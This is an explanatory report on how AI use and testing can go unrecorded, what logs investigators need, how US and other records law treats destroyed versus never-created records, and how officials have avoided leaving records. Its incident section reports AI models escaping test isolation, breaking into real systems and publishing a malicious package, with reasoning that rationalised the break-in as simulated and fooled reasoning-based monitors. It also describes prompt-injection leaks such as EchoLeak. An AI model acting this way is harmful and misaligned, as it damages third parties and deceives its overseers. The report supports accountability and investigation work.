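# Deliberately Unrecorded AI Use and Testing: Effects on Accountability and Options for Retention Rules

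## What does it mean to choose not to keep a record of AI use?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft official letters, write software, screen job applicants and carry out tasks online. Each use can leave a record of what someone asked for and what the system did. Courts, regulators, auditors, journalists and the organisations using AI rely on such records when something goes wrong. An organisation that wants to avoid questions can prevent these records from being created. Officials and executives did this long before AI by settling matters over the phone or in self-deleting messages. With AI, a setting is often enough, because the software's makers and owners choose what it logs.

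A record is information stored in a form that someone else can consult later, such as a letter, the minutes of a meeting or a saved chat. A log is a computer system's automatic record of what it received, did and returned. Engineers usually treat a log as a list of events, as does ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*.

### Non-creation, destruction and concealment

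Suppose a city housing office uses an AI system to rank applicants for flats. If the office switches logging off before the first application arrives, nobody can later look up why one family ranked below another. This is non-creation, which means deliberately preventing a record from existing. If the office logs every ranking but wipes the log when a rejected applicant complains, that is destruction, which means deleting an existing record. If it keeps the log but tells the applicant's lawyer that there isn't one, that is concealment, which means hiding a record from people entitled to see it.

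An outsider's chances of obtaining a log depend on whether it was hidden, destroyed or never created. A court order or an unhappy employee can expose a hidden log. A destroyed log may survive in a backup, and the people who used it remember that it existed. If no log was created, there is nothing to recover, and the applicant may never realise that anything is missing. The law also treats this case differently, since a duty to preserve records does not require anyone to create them.

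Deletion timers fall between destroying a record and never creating one. A log that erases itself after a day did exist, so its loss counts as destruction, but the office made its choice before ranking anyone, as it would have if it had switched logging off. Zero data retention, an arrangement under which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, is closer to non-creation because the text passes through the provider's computers without becoming something a third person could consult.

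### What AI use can leave behind, and with whom

Four parties might hold a record of AI use. The user gives the system instructions, the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or services, the developer is the organisation that built it, and the cloud host supplies the computers it runs on. One company may have several of these roles.

| Record | What it contains | Who could hold it |
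|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A person's prompts and the system's replies | The user; the deployer; the developer, if the model runs on its service; the cloud host, if it stores the deployer's data |
| Activity log | The inputs, outputs and tool use of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) | Whoever runs the agent: deployer, developer or user |
| Reasoning text | The working-out that a model writes before it acts | Usually the developer; the deployer or user if the product passes it on |
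| Evaluation record | The set-up, transcripts and results of a test | The developer and any outside testing firm |
| Staff discussion of results | Emails, chats and minutes about what a result means | The developer or deployer; nobody, if the talk was only spoken |

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that whoever operates a system can in principle access its inputs but may choose not to collect or store them, out of respect for users' privacy. An outside service that an agent calls, such as a flight-booking site, has access only to its own part of the exchange.

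The choice can also involve two organisations, the developer and the deployer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to build agents that can log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected, and on deployers to configure that logging for their own setting and protect it from tampering. An activity log may therefore be missing because the developer never built the function or because the deployer never turned it on.

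Staff discussion matters too, although, unlike the other items in the table, it leaves a record only if people write things down or record themselves. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators need organisational records, such as approvals and documented safeguards, as well as technical ones. For example, a log may include a failed test but not who decided to release the product anyway.

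### What overseers do with the records

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put its stored evaluation records to most of these uses in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, its competitor OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed. Without the transcripts, the break-ins might well have stayed unknown.

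Anthropic used the transcripts to reconstruct events in detail. One model, Claude Mythos 5, tried and failed to get a phone number and found a free email provider instead. It then opened an account on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran.

Responsibility was harder to determine from the transcripts. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. A transcript preserves the prompt, but an investigator would need the firms' correspondence to learn which of them had agreed to close the connection. Attribution is even harder when many copies of an agent work together, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting identifier for each copy.

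The records also let Anthropic check the models' stated reasons for their actions. In July Anthropic largely accepted the explanation in the models' reasoning text, that the targets were part of a simulation, and classed the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models themselves. It revised that view in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the stored transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the network was real barely changed the model's behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and conceded that the company had relied too heavily on the model's own words. Anthropic could not have made this correction from a summary. The new account was less comfortable for the company than the first, although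 a company checking itself is not independent oversight.

Looking for patterns requires far more material. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, and then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Automatic scans flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, which found nothing else as serious. If the company had deleted evaluation transcripts after thirty days, the record of the January run would have been gone for months by August. Such delays are a general problem because records must last until somebody notices that something went wrong. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not automatic monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents they studied in generative AI cloud services.

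Outside investigators depend on the records the developer has kept. Two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises examining the Hugging Face attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants full investigations to cover which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. To answer the question about training, investigators need records that the developer made before anyone had a reason to expect an inquiry.

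### Which records test which causes

How much an organisation needs to keep depends on what an investigator will want to find out. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) address this question for agents by drawing on aviation, where analysts trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

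System factors come from how the developer built the agent and stay the same wherever it runs. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors, such as a vague request, a tool with more access than the task needs, or a web page with planted instructions, vary with the occasion. Cognitive errors come last in the chain, when the agent overlooks an input, misunderstands it, picks a bad course of action or carries out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable faults in behaviour, without claiming that agents think as people do.

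For each kind of cause they list the information that would confirm it or rule it out:

- **System factors:** logs from the scaffolding, system documentation, and change logs for each version.
- **Contextual factors:** the user's prompts, the outside material that the agent took in, and details of its tools.
- **Cognitive errors:** reasoning text, together with the agent's responses and actions. Both also help with the other two kinds of cause.

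Change logs can matter even to the developer. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI's best explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

The framework is meant for generating hypotheses, and Ezell and colleagues do not claim that its list of causes is complete. Their one extended case is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, an attack known as prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories left out the material that would explain why Copilot followed the instructions. Without that material, Ezell and colleagues could name likely factors of all three kinds but could not determine which of the possible cognitive errors had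 occurred.

### A worked example

Suppose something similar happens at an accounting firm. An employee asks the firm's agent to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains hidden text, and seconds later the agent sends that stranger a client's tax file.

With a full activity log, an investigator can read the stranger's email as the agent received it and find the planted instruction. The employee's prompt shows whether she accidentally asked for the file to be sent. Entries from the scaffolding show whether the filter for malicious messages examined the email and let it through or never ran, which are faults that need different repairs. The reasoning text may help the investigator tell whether the agent mistook the hidden text for the employee's request or recognised that it came from an outsider and obeyed anyway.

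That last finding is the least reliable, because reasoning text does not always match the process that produced the action. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, those that relied on reasoning text accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated and missed the attack. An activity log alone also cannot show whether something in training had made the agent easy to fool. The investigator needs the developer's documentation and a chance to rerun the same version to determine that.

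Suppose the firm kept only timestamps. The agent opened the email at 9:14:02, opened the tax file at 9:14:05 and sent a message at 9:14:09. The order and speed make the stranger's email a plausible cause of the leak. But the same times would fit a careless request from the employee, or a wrong address on a message meant for a colleague, so the investigator would know when the leak happened but could only guess why. Ezell and colleagues count timestamps and identifiers as useful for investigating all three kinds of cause, but as labels on a log's contents, which this firm would not have.

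If the firm keeps no record of the agent's activity, it may learn of the leak from its client. The investigator may still find the stranger's email in the inbox and a log on the mail server. If those are gone too, nobody can show whether the agent or an employee sent the file. The firm can then blame whichever it prefers, and the agent stays in use with the same flaw.

### Telling a deliberate gap from an ordinary one

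Many gaps in records of AI use have ordinary explanations. According to Ezell and colleagues, many developers and deployers keep logs only briefly because of cost and privacy policies. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that people run on their own machines and classed session history and log files as temporary data that the agent doesn't need after a task ends. Most of these agents write a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite, so an attacker may also have caused a gap.

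Cost and privacy are legitimate reasons not to keep records. A clinic may deliberately choose not to keep patients' conversations with a symptom checker, for example, without trying to avoid scrutiny. A later investigator loses the same information whatever the motive, but avoiding scrutiny is more blameworthy. Four signs help overseers identify when that is the motive.

The clearest sign that someone chose not to keep a record is a stated motive, such as a manager telling staff to use a particular tool because it leaves nothing for a court to request. Such statements are probably rare, since a person who is careful to avoid records of AI use will also avoid recording the reason.

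A departure from the usual default is easier to observe. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A customer who negotiates an exception to such a default has made a decision and should be able to explain it, while one who keeps the default may never have thought about it. If a product keeps nothing unless someone turns logging on, an empty log is much weaker evidence of a deliberate choice.

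Timing can strengthen or weaken the suspicion. Switching logging off in the week after a regulator's letter looks worse than doing so during a planned software change, though the timing may be a coincidence.

Selective recording is perhaps the most useful sign to an outsider, who can compare the official reason for discarding records with which ones were kept. If a developer keeps the transcripts of tests that its model passed and discards those of tests that it failed, storage cost cannot be the explanation, because both take up similar space. The significance of selective recording depends on which records are kept. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was also selective, but it preserved the cases that an investigator would most want to see, by keeping material for up to two years where the company had detected a breach of its usage rules.

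To judge defaults and timing, an overseer needs to know who changed the logging settings and when. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping a complete, time-stamped record of configuration changes. If that record covered logging settings, it would provide this information without storing any conversations.

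## Does the law require records to be made, or only forbid destroying them?

An overseer who concludes that a gap in the records was deliberate still needs a law that forbids such gaps. In the United States, the rules on evidence and on public access both apply to records that already exist, so courts punish destroying records far more readily than failing to make them. Federal agencies must make records, but outsiders have little power to enforce that duty.

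### Losing electronic evidence

A party to a lawsuit commits spoliation when it loses or destroys evidence that it had a duty to preserve. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court may do when that evidence was electronic. The rule itself imposes no duty to preserve evidence, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015). Judges had already developed that duty in their decisions.

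The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be months before one is filed. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, a subpoena or the discovery of a possible claim can be enough. The firm found in July 2026 that no court had set a stricter standard for AI prompts and outputs. Once the duty begins, the organisation should impose a litigation hold, which suspends the deletion of relevant material. Rule 37(e) does not cover material lost before the duty began. In a note reproduced on the legal blog e-Discovery Team, the committee behind the rule added that breaking another retention requirement does not necessarily breach the duty owed in the lawsuit. A company that ignored a statute on AI logs might therefore have to answer to a regulator but face no sanction in a private claim.

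Information counts as lost only if the party cannot restore it or replace it from another source. If a deleted chat survives on the AI provider's servers, the court should take no further measures. The party must also have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, so a flood or a cyberattack may excuse the loss. Automatic deletion is a weaker excuse. The committee treated routine, good-faith deletion as relevant to whether a party took reasonable steps, but warned that a party expecting a lawsuit may have to stop it. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that the company had been deleting, reportedly under its standard practice. Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) concludes from the order that routine deletion is no defence once a legal hold applies.

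If the loss damages the other side's case, which lawyers call prejudice, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might bar the party at fault from using some of its own evidence, or let both sides tell the jury about the missing material. The rule leaves judges to decide who must prove prejudice, because it may be unfair to make the other side prove what a lost document contained.

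A court may impose the most severe measures only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. These measures include dismissing a claim, giving judgment against a defendant, and drawing an adverse inference, which is a conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Gross negligence is not enough. The committee reasoned that people who destroy evidence to keep it out of court probably had something to fear from it, whereas careless people lose helpful and harmful evidence alike. Before 2015 several federal appeals courts had treated negligence as enough, and the article *Rule 37(e)* (2015) points out that the change did not alter the law on physical evidence. Those courts could therefore still punish a party more severely for carelessly losing a paper file than for carelessly losing a chat.

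Courts can infer intent from a party's failure to preserve records. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York held that the former basketball player Charles Oakley, who had taken no steps to save his text messages, was "so stunningly derelict as to evince intentionality". The judge allowed an adverse inference but refused to dismiss Oakley's case, according to eDiscovery Today's *Stunningly Derelict Attempt to Preserve Test Messages Leads to Sanctions* (2025). A year later a federal court in Illinois found intentional spoliation by an insurer that had failed to suspend automatic deletion, according to Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026).

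Some state courts set a lower standard. Delaware's version of the rule allows an adverse inference for recklessness. The Delaware Court of Chancery imposed sanctions in a 2024 case in which a hedge fund's head trader admitted that his iPhone had kept deleting texts older than thirty days even after he received a litigation hold.

Judges also have powers over lawyers that do not depend on Rule 37(e). In May 2026, a federal court in Alabama used those powers to suspend a lawyer who had deleted his ChatGPT logs to hide invented citations. Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs* describes the case.

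### Evidence that nobody created

Rule 37(e) applies to the loss of records that once existed. In 2023, in *Walkie Check Productions v. ViacomCBS*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan had to decide what follows when records were never made. According to the law firm Sidley's account of the case, a production company accused the television network BET of copying its idea for a show. BET had streamed about 90 episodes live on Instagram and Facebook, which did not record them automatically, and could hand over only 39. The production company complained that BET kept streaming without recording for six months after receiving a letter that threatened a lawsuit.

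Judge Failla refused to impose sanctions. She held that a duty to preserve applies to evidence that already exists, and that a party that fails to create a record has not committed spoliation, even if it knew a claim was coming. She added that BET had been negligent at most, and that the two shows were too different for the missing episodes to matter. Those further reasons made the case easy to decide, but other courts had already made the same distinction. In 2005, a federal court in New Jersey did so in a dispute over a contaminated petrol station, described in eDiscovery Law's *Failure to Create Data Distinguished from Spoliation and Not Subject to Sanction*. In 2006, another court compared a demand for unsaved chat-room comments to a demand that a company record its incoming phone calls, according to eDiscovery Law's *Court Rejects Spoliation Claim Based on Alleged Failure to Preserve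 Chat Room* (2007).

The comparison with phone calls is a good argument for the rule, because a duty to record whatever might matter in a future lawsuit would have no obvious limit and would take in a great deal of private talk. But it suits AI poorly, since speech on the phone vanishes unless someone records it, while an exchange with a chatbot is already text, and many products save it by default. Judge Failla distinguished an earlier case about a locomotive whose event recorder had captured data automatically. A chatbot with its history switched on resembles that locomotive, but under zero data retention it looks more like the live stream, so the legal answer may depend on a setting the party chose. Lawyers already warn clients about deleting data that has been recorded. In a comment published by Exterro, David Cohen of the law firm Reed Smith noted that failing to switch off automatic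 deletion of such data can be spoliation.

A court can order a party to start keeping data that its systems are set not to keep. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California held that data passing through the server memory of TorrentSpy, a file-sharing site, counted as electronically stored information. TorrentSpy had logging switched off, and the court ordered it to start keeping the data but imposed no sanctions for data already lost. An opponent can ask for such an order only if it knows early enough that the data is disappearing.

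Failing to create a record can also hurt a party that later needs it. In November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut upheld an order that an environmental group disclose the AI prompts its expert witness's team had used to select documents. The group had said that it stored no experimental prompts, and no complete record existed, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Federal rules let a court exclude evidence when a party fails to make a required disclosure, so a party with a gap like this could lose its expert even if no one proves spoliation. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive goes further by letting courts presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence.

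Prosecutors have more freedom than civil courts to ask why a company kept no records. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how they should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programmes, among other factors, when deciding whether to bring charges. Under the guidance, they are to ask whether a choice of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A company may therefore still choose to keep no records, but it would be wise to have a good reason. Nobody yet knows how much weight prosecutors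 will give to a poor reason.

### Public access and the Kissinger case

Freedom of information laws give the public a right to request records held by government. Like the law of spoliation, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) does not require anyone to create records. The leading case concerns Henry Kissinger's telephone notes.

While Kissinger was national security adviser and then secretary of state, his secretaries monitored his calls and typed up summaries and transcripts. In late 1976, shortly before leaving office, he moved these notes from the State Department to a private estate and then donated them to the Library of Congress, which FOIA does not cover. Journalists later requested the notes from the State Department. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the department had not withheld them, because it no longer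 possessed them. The Court wrote that FOIA "does not obligate agencies to create or retain documents" and only requires them to give access to those they have created and kept.

The dispute over Kissinger's notes was about their removal, but the Court's reasoning applies equally to notes that were never made. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in part, objected that the decision gave departing officials an incentive to take embarrassing files with them. An official who never makes notes can avoid disclosure without having to remove anything. Local access laws can have the same limit. According to the D.C. Office of Open Government, the District's access law covers existing records, and a separate statute governs how agencies keep them.

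### The federal duty to make records

The Federal Records Act requires federal agencies to "make and preserve" records that adequately document their decisions and essential transactions (44 U.S.C. 3101). This duty extends to substantive decisions reached orally. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* repeats this point but otherwise leaves each agency to decide which AI material counts as a record.

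The duty to make records is limited. Jason Baron, a former director of litigation at the National Archives, gave evidence for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over White House records. In *Declaration of Jason R. Baron* (2026), he states that, to his knowledge, no official has ever read the law as requiring notes of every call and meeting. Guidance from 1995 asked agencies to document conversations about significant business. An official who settles a policy by phone should therefore record the decision, though not necessarily the conversation. The rules for written messages are stricter. An official who creates a record on a private messaging account must copy it to an official account within 20 days.

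Agencies are largely responsible for enforcing the law on themselves. If the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, finds a violation, the law provides for a written warning to the agency and, if nothing changes, a report to the president and Congress. The Archivist cannot fine anyone. When someone unlawfully removes or destroys records, the agency head and the Archivist must ask the attorney general to sue to recover them, but a lawsuit cannot recover a record that nobody made. The main criminal statute on federal records covers concealing, removing or destroying records and does not mention failure to create them.

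Members of the public can do even less, because the Supreme Court also held in the Kissinger case that the Federal Records Act gives private parties no right to sue. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed outsiders to challenge an agency's recordkeeping guidelines as inadequate, or to challenge a failure to involve the attorney general, but not to sue because an official ignored the guidelines. A requester who suspects that an official consulted a chatbot and deliberately kept no record would therefore have to challenge the agency's rules instead of the official's conduct. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions.

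The White House has its own records statute, the Presidential Records Act. After the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act was unconstitutional, a White House memo of 2 April 2026 told staff to preserve text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or action or contained information unavailable elsewhere. Baron found no basis for that test in either records act.

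### Duties to document elsewhere

A duty to document is a legal duty to create a record of a decision or action, not just to keep existing records. One of the plainest is section 17 of New Zealand's Public Records Act 2005, which requires every public office and local authority to "create and maintain full and accurate records" of its affairs, in line with normal, prudent business practice. The duty covers contracted-out matters, so a ministry could not escape it by hiring a firm to run its AI system.

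Wilful or negligent breaches are an offence, with fines of up to NZ$5,000 for an individual and NZ$10,000 for an organisation. Prosecutions appear to have been extremely rare, if any have occurred. The chief archivist also commissions regular audits, but an audit of policies and systems reveals little about a conversation that nobody wrote up. New Zealand's Official Information Act 1982 partly makes up for this because, unlike FOIA, it covers information that officials hold only in their memories. A requester can therefore ask what a minister decided at a meeting without minutes.

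The Canadian province of British Columbia added a duty to document government decisions to its law in 2017, after a scandal over deleted emails, and the duty took effect in 2019. The Information Management Act makes the head of each government body responsible for having an appropriate system for creating an adequate record of the body's decisions. Because the duty concerns the system, one undocumented decision does not necessarily break the law. A civil servant, the chief records officer, issues directives under the act, which sets no fine for an official who fails to record a decision. In 2016, Canada's information commissioners had called for duties to document with effective oversight and enforcement. In the email scandal, a ministerial aide was fined C$2,500 for misleading the province's information commissioner, not for deleting emails.

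There is little evidence that either law has made officials write more down. The effect is hard to measure because a researcher would have to count decisions that left no record.

### One chat, three endings

Suppose that on 1 March a purchasing manager at a US manufacturer asks a chatbot for help dropping a supplier. On 20 April the supplier writes that it will sue for breach of contract. Nobody at the manufacturer foresaw a lawsuit before that letter, and no other copy of the chat survives. In the last column of the table, the manager instead works for a federal agency, the chat was a federal record if anyone saved it, and a FOIA request for it arrives on 20 April.

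| What happened to the chat | Likely result in the lawsuit | Likely result at a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| The software never saved it | No spoliation, because nothing existed to preserve; the supplier can still question the manager under oath | The agency has nothing to release; it may have failed to document its decision, but the requester cannot sue over that |
| A 30-day timer deleted it on 31 March | No sanction under Rule 37(e), because the duty to preserve began on 20 April | The agency has nothing to release; the deletion was lawful only if an approved records schedule allowed it |
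| The manager deleted it on 21 April | Spoliation; the timing suggests intent, so the court may draw an adverse inference or go further | The deletion was unlawful and may have been a crime |

The second result depends heavily on the dates. If the manager had used the chatbot on 1 April, the timer would have run out on 1 May, after the supplier's letter, and the manufacturer should have stopped it. An adverse inference would then depend on whether the manufacturer left the timer running on purpose.

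The chat's contents could also affect when the duty to preserve began. If the manager had asked in March how to defend the company against the supplier's likely claim, the question would suggest that she already foresaw a lawsuit, and so that the duty began before the timer ran out. With the chat gone, the supplier might never be able to prove that she foresaw one.

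## How have public officials avoided leaving records?

Officials in several countries have escaped scrutiny by exploiting the gaps in these laws, and sometimes by breaking them. The known cases mostly came to light because someone made a mistake or told others. One official added a journalist to a private chat, another boasted in writing, and a third told a newspaper about her text messages. Officials who made decisions in unrecorded conversations and never disclosed them would not appear here, so the cases show which techniques exist but not how common they are. Text messages are probably overrepresented compared with conversations, because a text can survive on someone else's phone.

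### Deleted messages

In March 2025 Michael Waltz, then the US national security adviser, set up a group chat about planned strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. He used Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages after a set time. The group included the vice president and the secretaries of state and defence. Waltz also added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, apparently by accident. On 15 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted the timing of the strikes about two hours before the first bombs were due to fall. Nine days later Goldberg reported that Waltz had set some messages to disappear after one week and others after four.

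American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued the next day under the Federal Records Act. Judge James Boasberg of the federal court in Washington ordered the officials to save what they still had, which in some cases was very little. A CIA official told the court that the director's phone still held the chat's name and settings but none of its substance. In June, Boasberg held that the group had not shown he could do anything about messages already deleted. He limited his order to messages still at risk of deletion, which the attorney general could act to save.

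The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending operational details from a personal phone, and that the messages had not been kept as the law requires. The department could supply only part of the chat, so the investigators took the rest from *The Atlantic*. They could reconstruct the discussion only because Waltz had mistakenly invited the magazine's editor. Waltz lost his post in May 2025 and later became ambassador to the United Nations. No court punished anyone for the missing messages.

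In Scotland, ministers and civil servants deleted messages by hand. The public inquiry into the UK's response to Covid-19 heard in January 2024 that Nicola Sturgeon, first minister throughout the pandemic, had kept none of her WhatsApp messages about it. In 2021 she had assured a journalist that the inquiry would get them. The inquiry had to work from copies that other people had kept. In one chat, Jason Leitch, the national clinical director, called deleting WhatsApp messages a "pre-bed ritual". In another, the senior civil servant Ken Thomson reminded colleagues that freedom of information law covered their chat and that they should know where the button to clear it was.

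The officials had a partial excuse, because from late 2021 Scottish government guidance told them to copy the important points of a chat into official files and then delete the chat at least once a month. An official could follow this guidance and still destroy the only full account of a discussion. Scottish law makes it a crime to destroy information to prevent its release, but only once someone has requested it. Sturgeon's successor, Humza Yousaf, apologized over the affair, but apparently no one was prosecuted.

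In December 2024, after an outside review, the Scottish government announced that it would stop using WhatsApp and similar apps for official business by the following spring. The change stops officials from using these apps for informal messages, but it may lead them to have some of those exchanges by phone instead, where nobody would have a copy.

### Decisions by word of mouth

Scott Pruitt headed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from February 2017 to July 2018. In August 2017, *The New York Times* reported, based on interviews with employees, that staff often had to leave their phones behind when they met him and that he sometimes told them not to take notes. The agency disputed the portrayal of Pruitt as secretive.

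Elizabeth Southerland, a senior official who had just retired from the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that in June 2017 the agency's economists received spoken instructions to redo a study of a rule protecting rivers and wetlands. The first study had found large economic benefits from preserving wetlands, and the new one gave no figure for them. Both studies exist, so a reader can see that the conclusion changed, but there is no record of who asked for the change or what reason they gave.

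Pruitt also wrote few emails. After suing for his correspondence, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said in 2018 that the agency had found only one email he had sent to anyone outside the agency in ten months. This could mean that he was avoiding scrutiny or that he preferred the telephone.

Two watchdog groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, sued the agency in 2018. *Armstrong v. Bush* prevented them from asking a court to punish Pruitt for particular conversations, so they argued that the agency's recordkeeping policies, including an unwritten practice of not creating records, broke the Federal Records Act. A federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss the case. The agency revised its records policy later that year, and no court appears to have decided whether Pruitt had deliberately avoided writing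 things down. He resigned in July 2018 amid investigations into his spending and other conduct.

### Evading information requests

Some officials delete records after somebody asks for them. In November 2014, British Columbia's transport ministry received a request for records about Highway 16, known as the Highway of Tears because many Indigenous women and girls have disappeared or been murdered along it. Tim Duncan, a political aide, found emails that seemed relevant. Duncan later said that a more senior aide, George Gretes, told him to delete them and, when he hesitated, took over the keyboard and deleted them himself.

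Duncan took the matter to the province's information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who accepted his account in an October 2015 report. She described the method as "triple deleting", in which a user moves an email to the deleted items folder, deletes it from there, and then overrides the backup that would keep it recoverable for 14 days. The third step makes an innocent explanation less likely, since someone tidying an inbox doesn't need to prevent recovery.

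Denham also found problems unrelated to the highway. The premier's deputy chief of staff routinely deleted her sent emails in bulk, and an official who handled information requests in the premier's office passed them on orally and tracked them on sticky notes. The public appears never to have learned what the highway emails said. Gretes resigned and later received the C$2,500 fine mentioned above. The scandal led to the province's duty to document decisions.

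David Morens, an adviser to Anthony Fauci at the US National Institutes of Health, moved correspondence to a private email account. In emails that a House of Representatives subcommittee published in 2024, he told scientists that he preferred Gmail because people constantly requested his official email under FOIA. He also wrote that a colleague who handled such requests had taught him "how to make emails disappear" before a search began. The messages concerned coronavirus research and the origins of Covid-19. Investigators obtained many of them from private accounts but cannot know how many he permanently deleted.

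Prosecutors indicted Morens in April 2026, and he pleaded guilty on 18 August, according to NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026). CBS News' *David Morens, former NIAID adviser, pleads guilty in COVID-19 records scheme* reports that he admitted one count of conspiracy to commit offences and to defraud the United States. The case is unusual because Morens left written evidence of both his method and his motive. If he had discussed coronavirus research only by phone, prosecutors would have had no hidden emails to use as evidence.

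### Treating a message as something other than a record

In April 2021 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told *The New York Times* that she had exchanged texts and calls for a month with Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive. They were discussing what became the European Union's largest vaccine contract, for up to 1.8 billion doses. The journalist Alexander Fanta asked for the texts, and the Commission replied that it held none.

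EU law gives the public access to documents in any medium, which on its face includes text messages. But the European Commission required staff to register a document only if it contained important information that was not short-lived, and it regarded texts as short-lived by nature. It therefore searched its register for the requested texts, which staff had not registered, and found nothing. In 2022 the European Ombudsman criticised this as maladministration, but her findings did not bind the Commission.

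*The New York Times* and its reporter Matina Stevi then made their own request and challenged the refusal in the EU's General Court, which annulled it on 14 May 2025. An EU institution is normally presumed to be right when it says that a document does not exist. The court held that the newspaper had overcome this presumption with its published interviews, so the Commission had to explain credibly where it had looked and why it could not find the texts. The Commission had never made clear whether someone had deleted them, whether the deletion was deliberate or automatic, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones. It also had not plausibly explained why texts about such a large purchase contained nothing important.

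The judgment pressed the Commission to explain why a record was missing, which the US cases discussed earlier rarely do. But the court did not order the release of the texts and could not recreate them. In a new reply that summer, the Commission said that von der Leyen's chief of staff had looked at the messages in 2021 and concluded that they had only been used to arrange calls. It said they were no longer available because von der Leyen had since replaced her phone. In July 2025, she survived a no-confidence vote in which her critics raised the affair.

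### Refusing the duty itself

In 2026 the White House went further by denying that Congress could require a president to keep records at all. Congress passed the Presidential Records Act in 1978, after Richard Nixon fought for control of his Watergate tapes. The act makes a president's official papers public property and requires the president to ensure that decisions are adequately documented and the records preserved. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* quotes the Justice Department's conclusion of 1 April that the president "need not further comply" with the act.

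That conclusion came from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch by custom treats as binding. The office's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) argues that none of Congress's powers extends to a president's papers, because the Constitution, not Congress, created the presidency. It also argues that the act strengthens Congress at the expense of an independent president. To support both arguments, the office noted that presidents treated their papers as private property until 1974, and that George Washington's cabinet agreed in 1792 that he could withhold papers from Congress when the public good required it. The office accepted that historical records "were inevitably lost" under this tradition.

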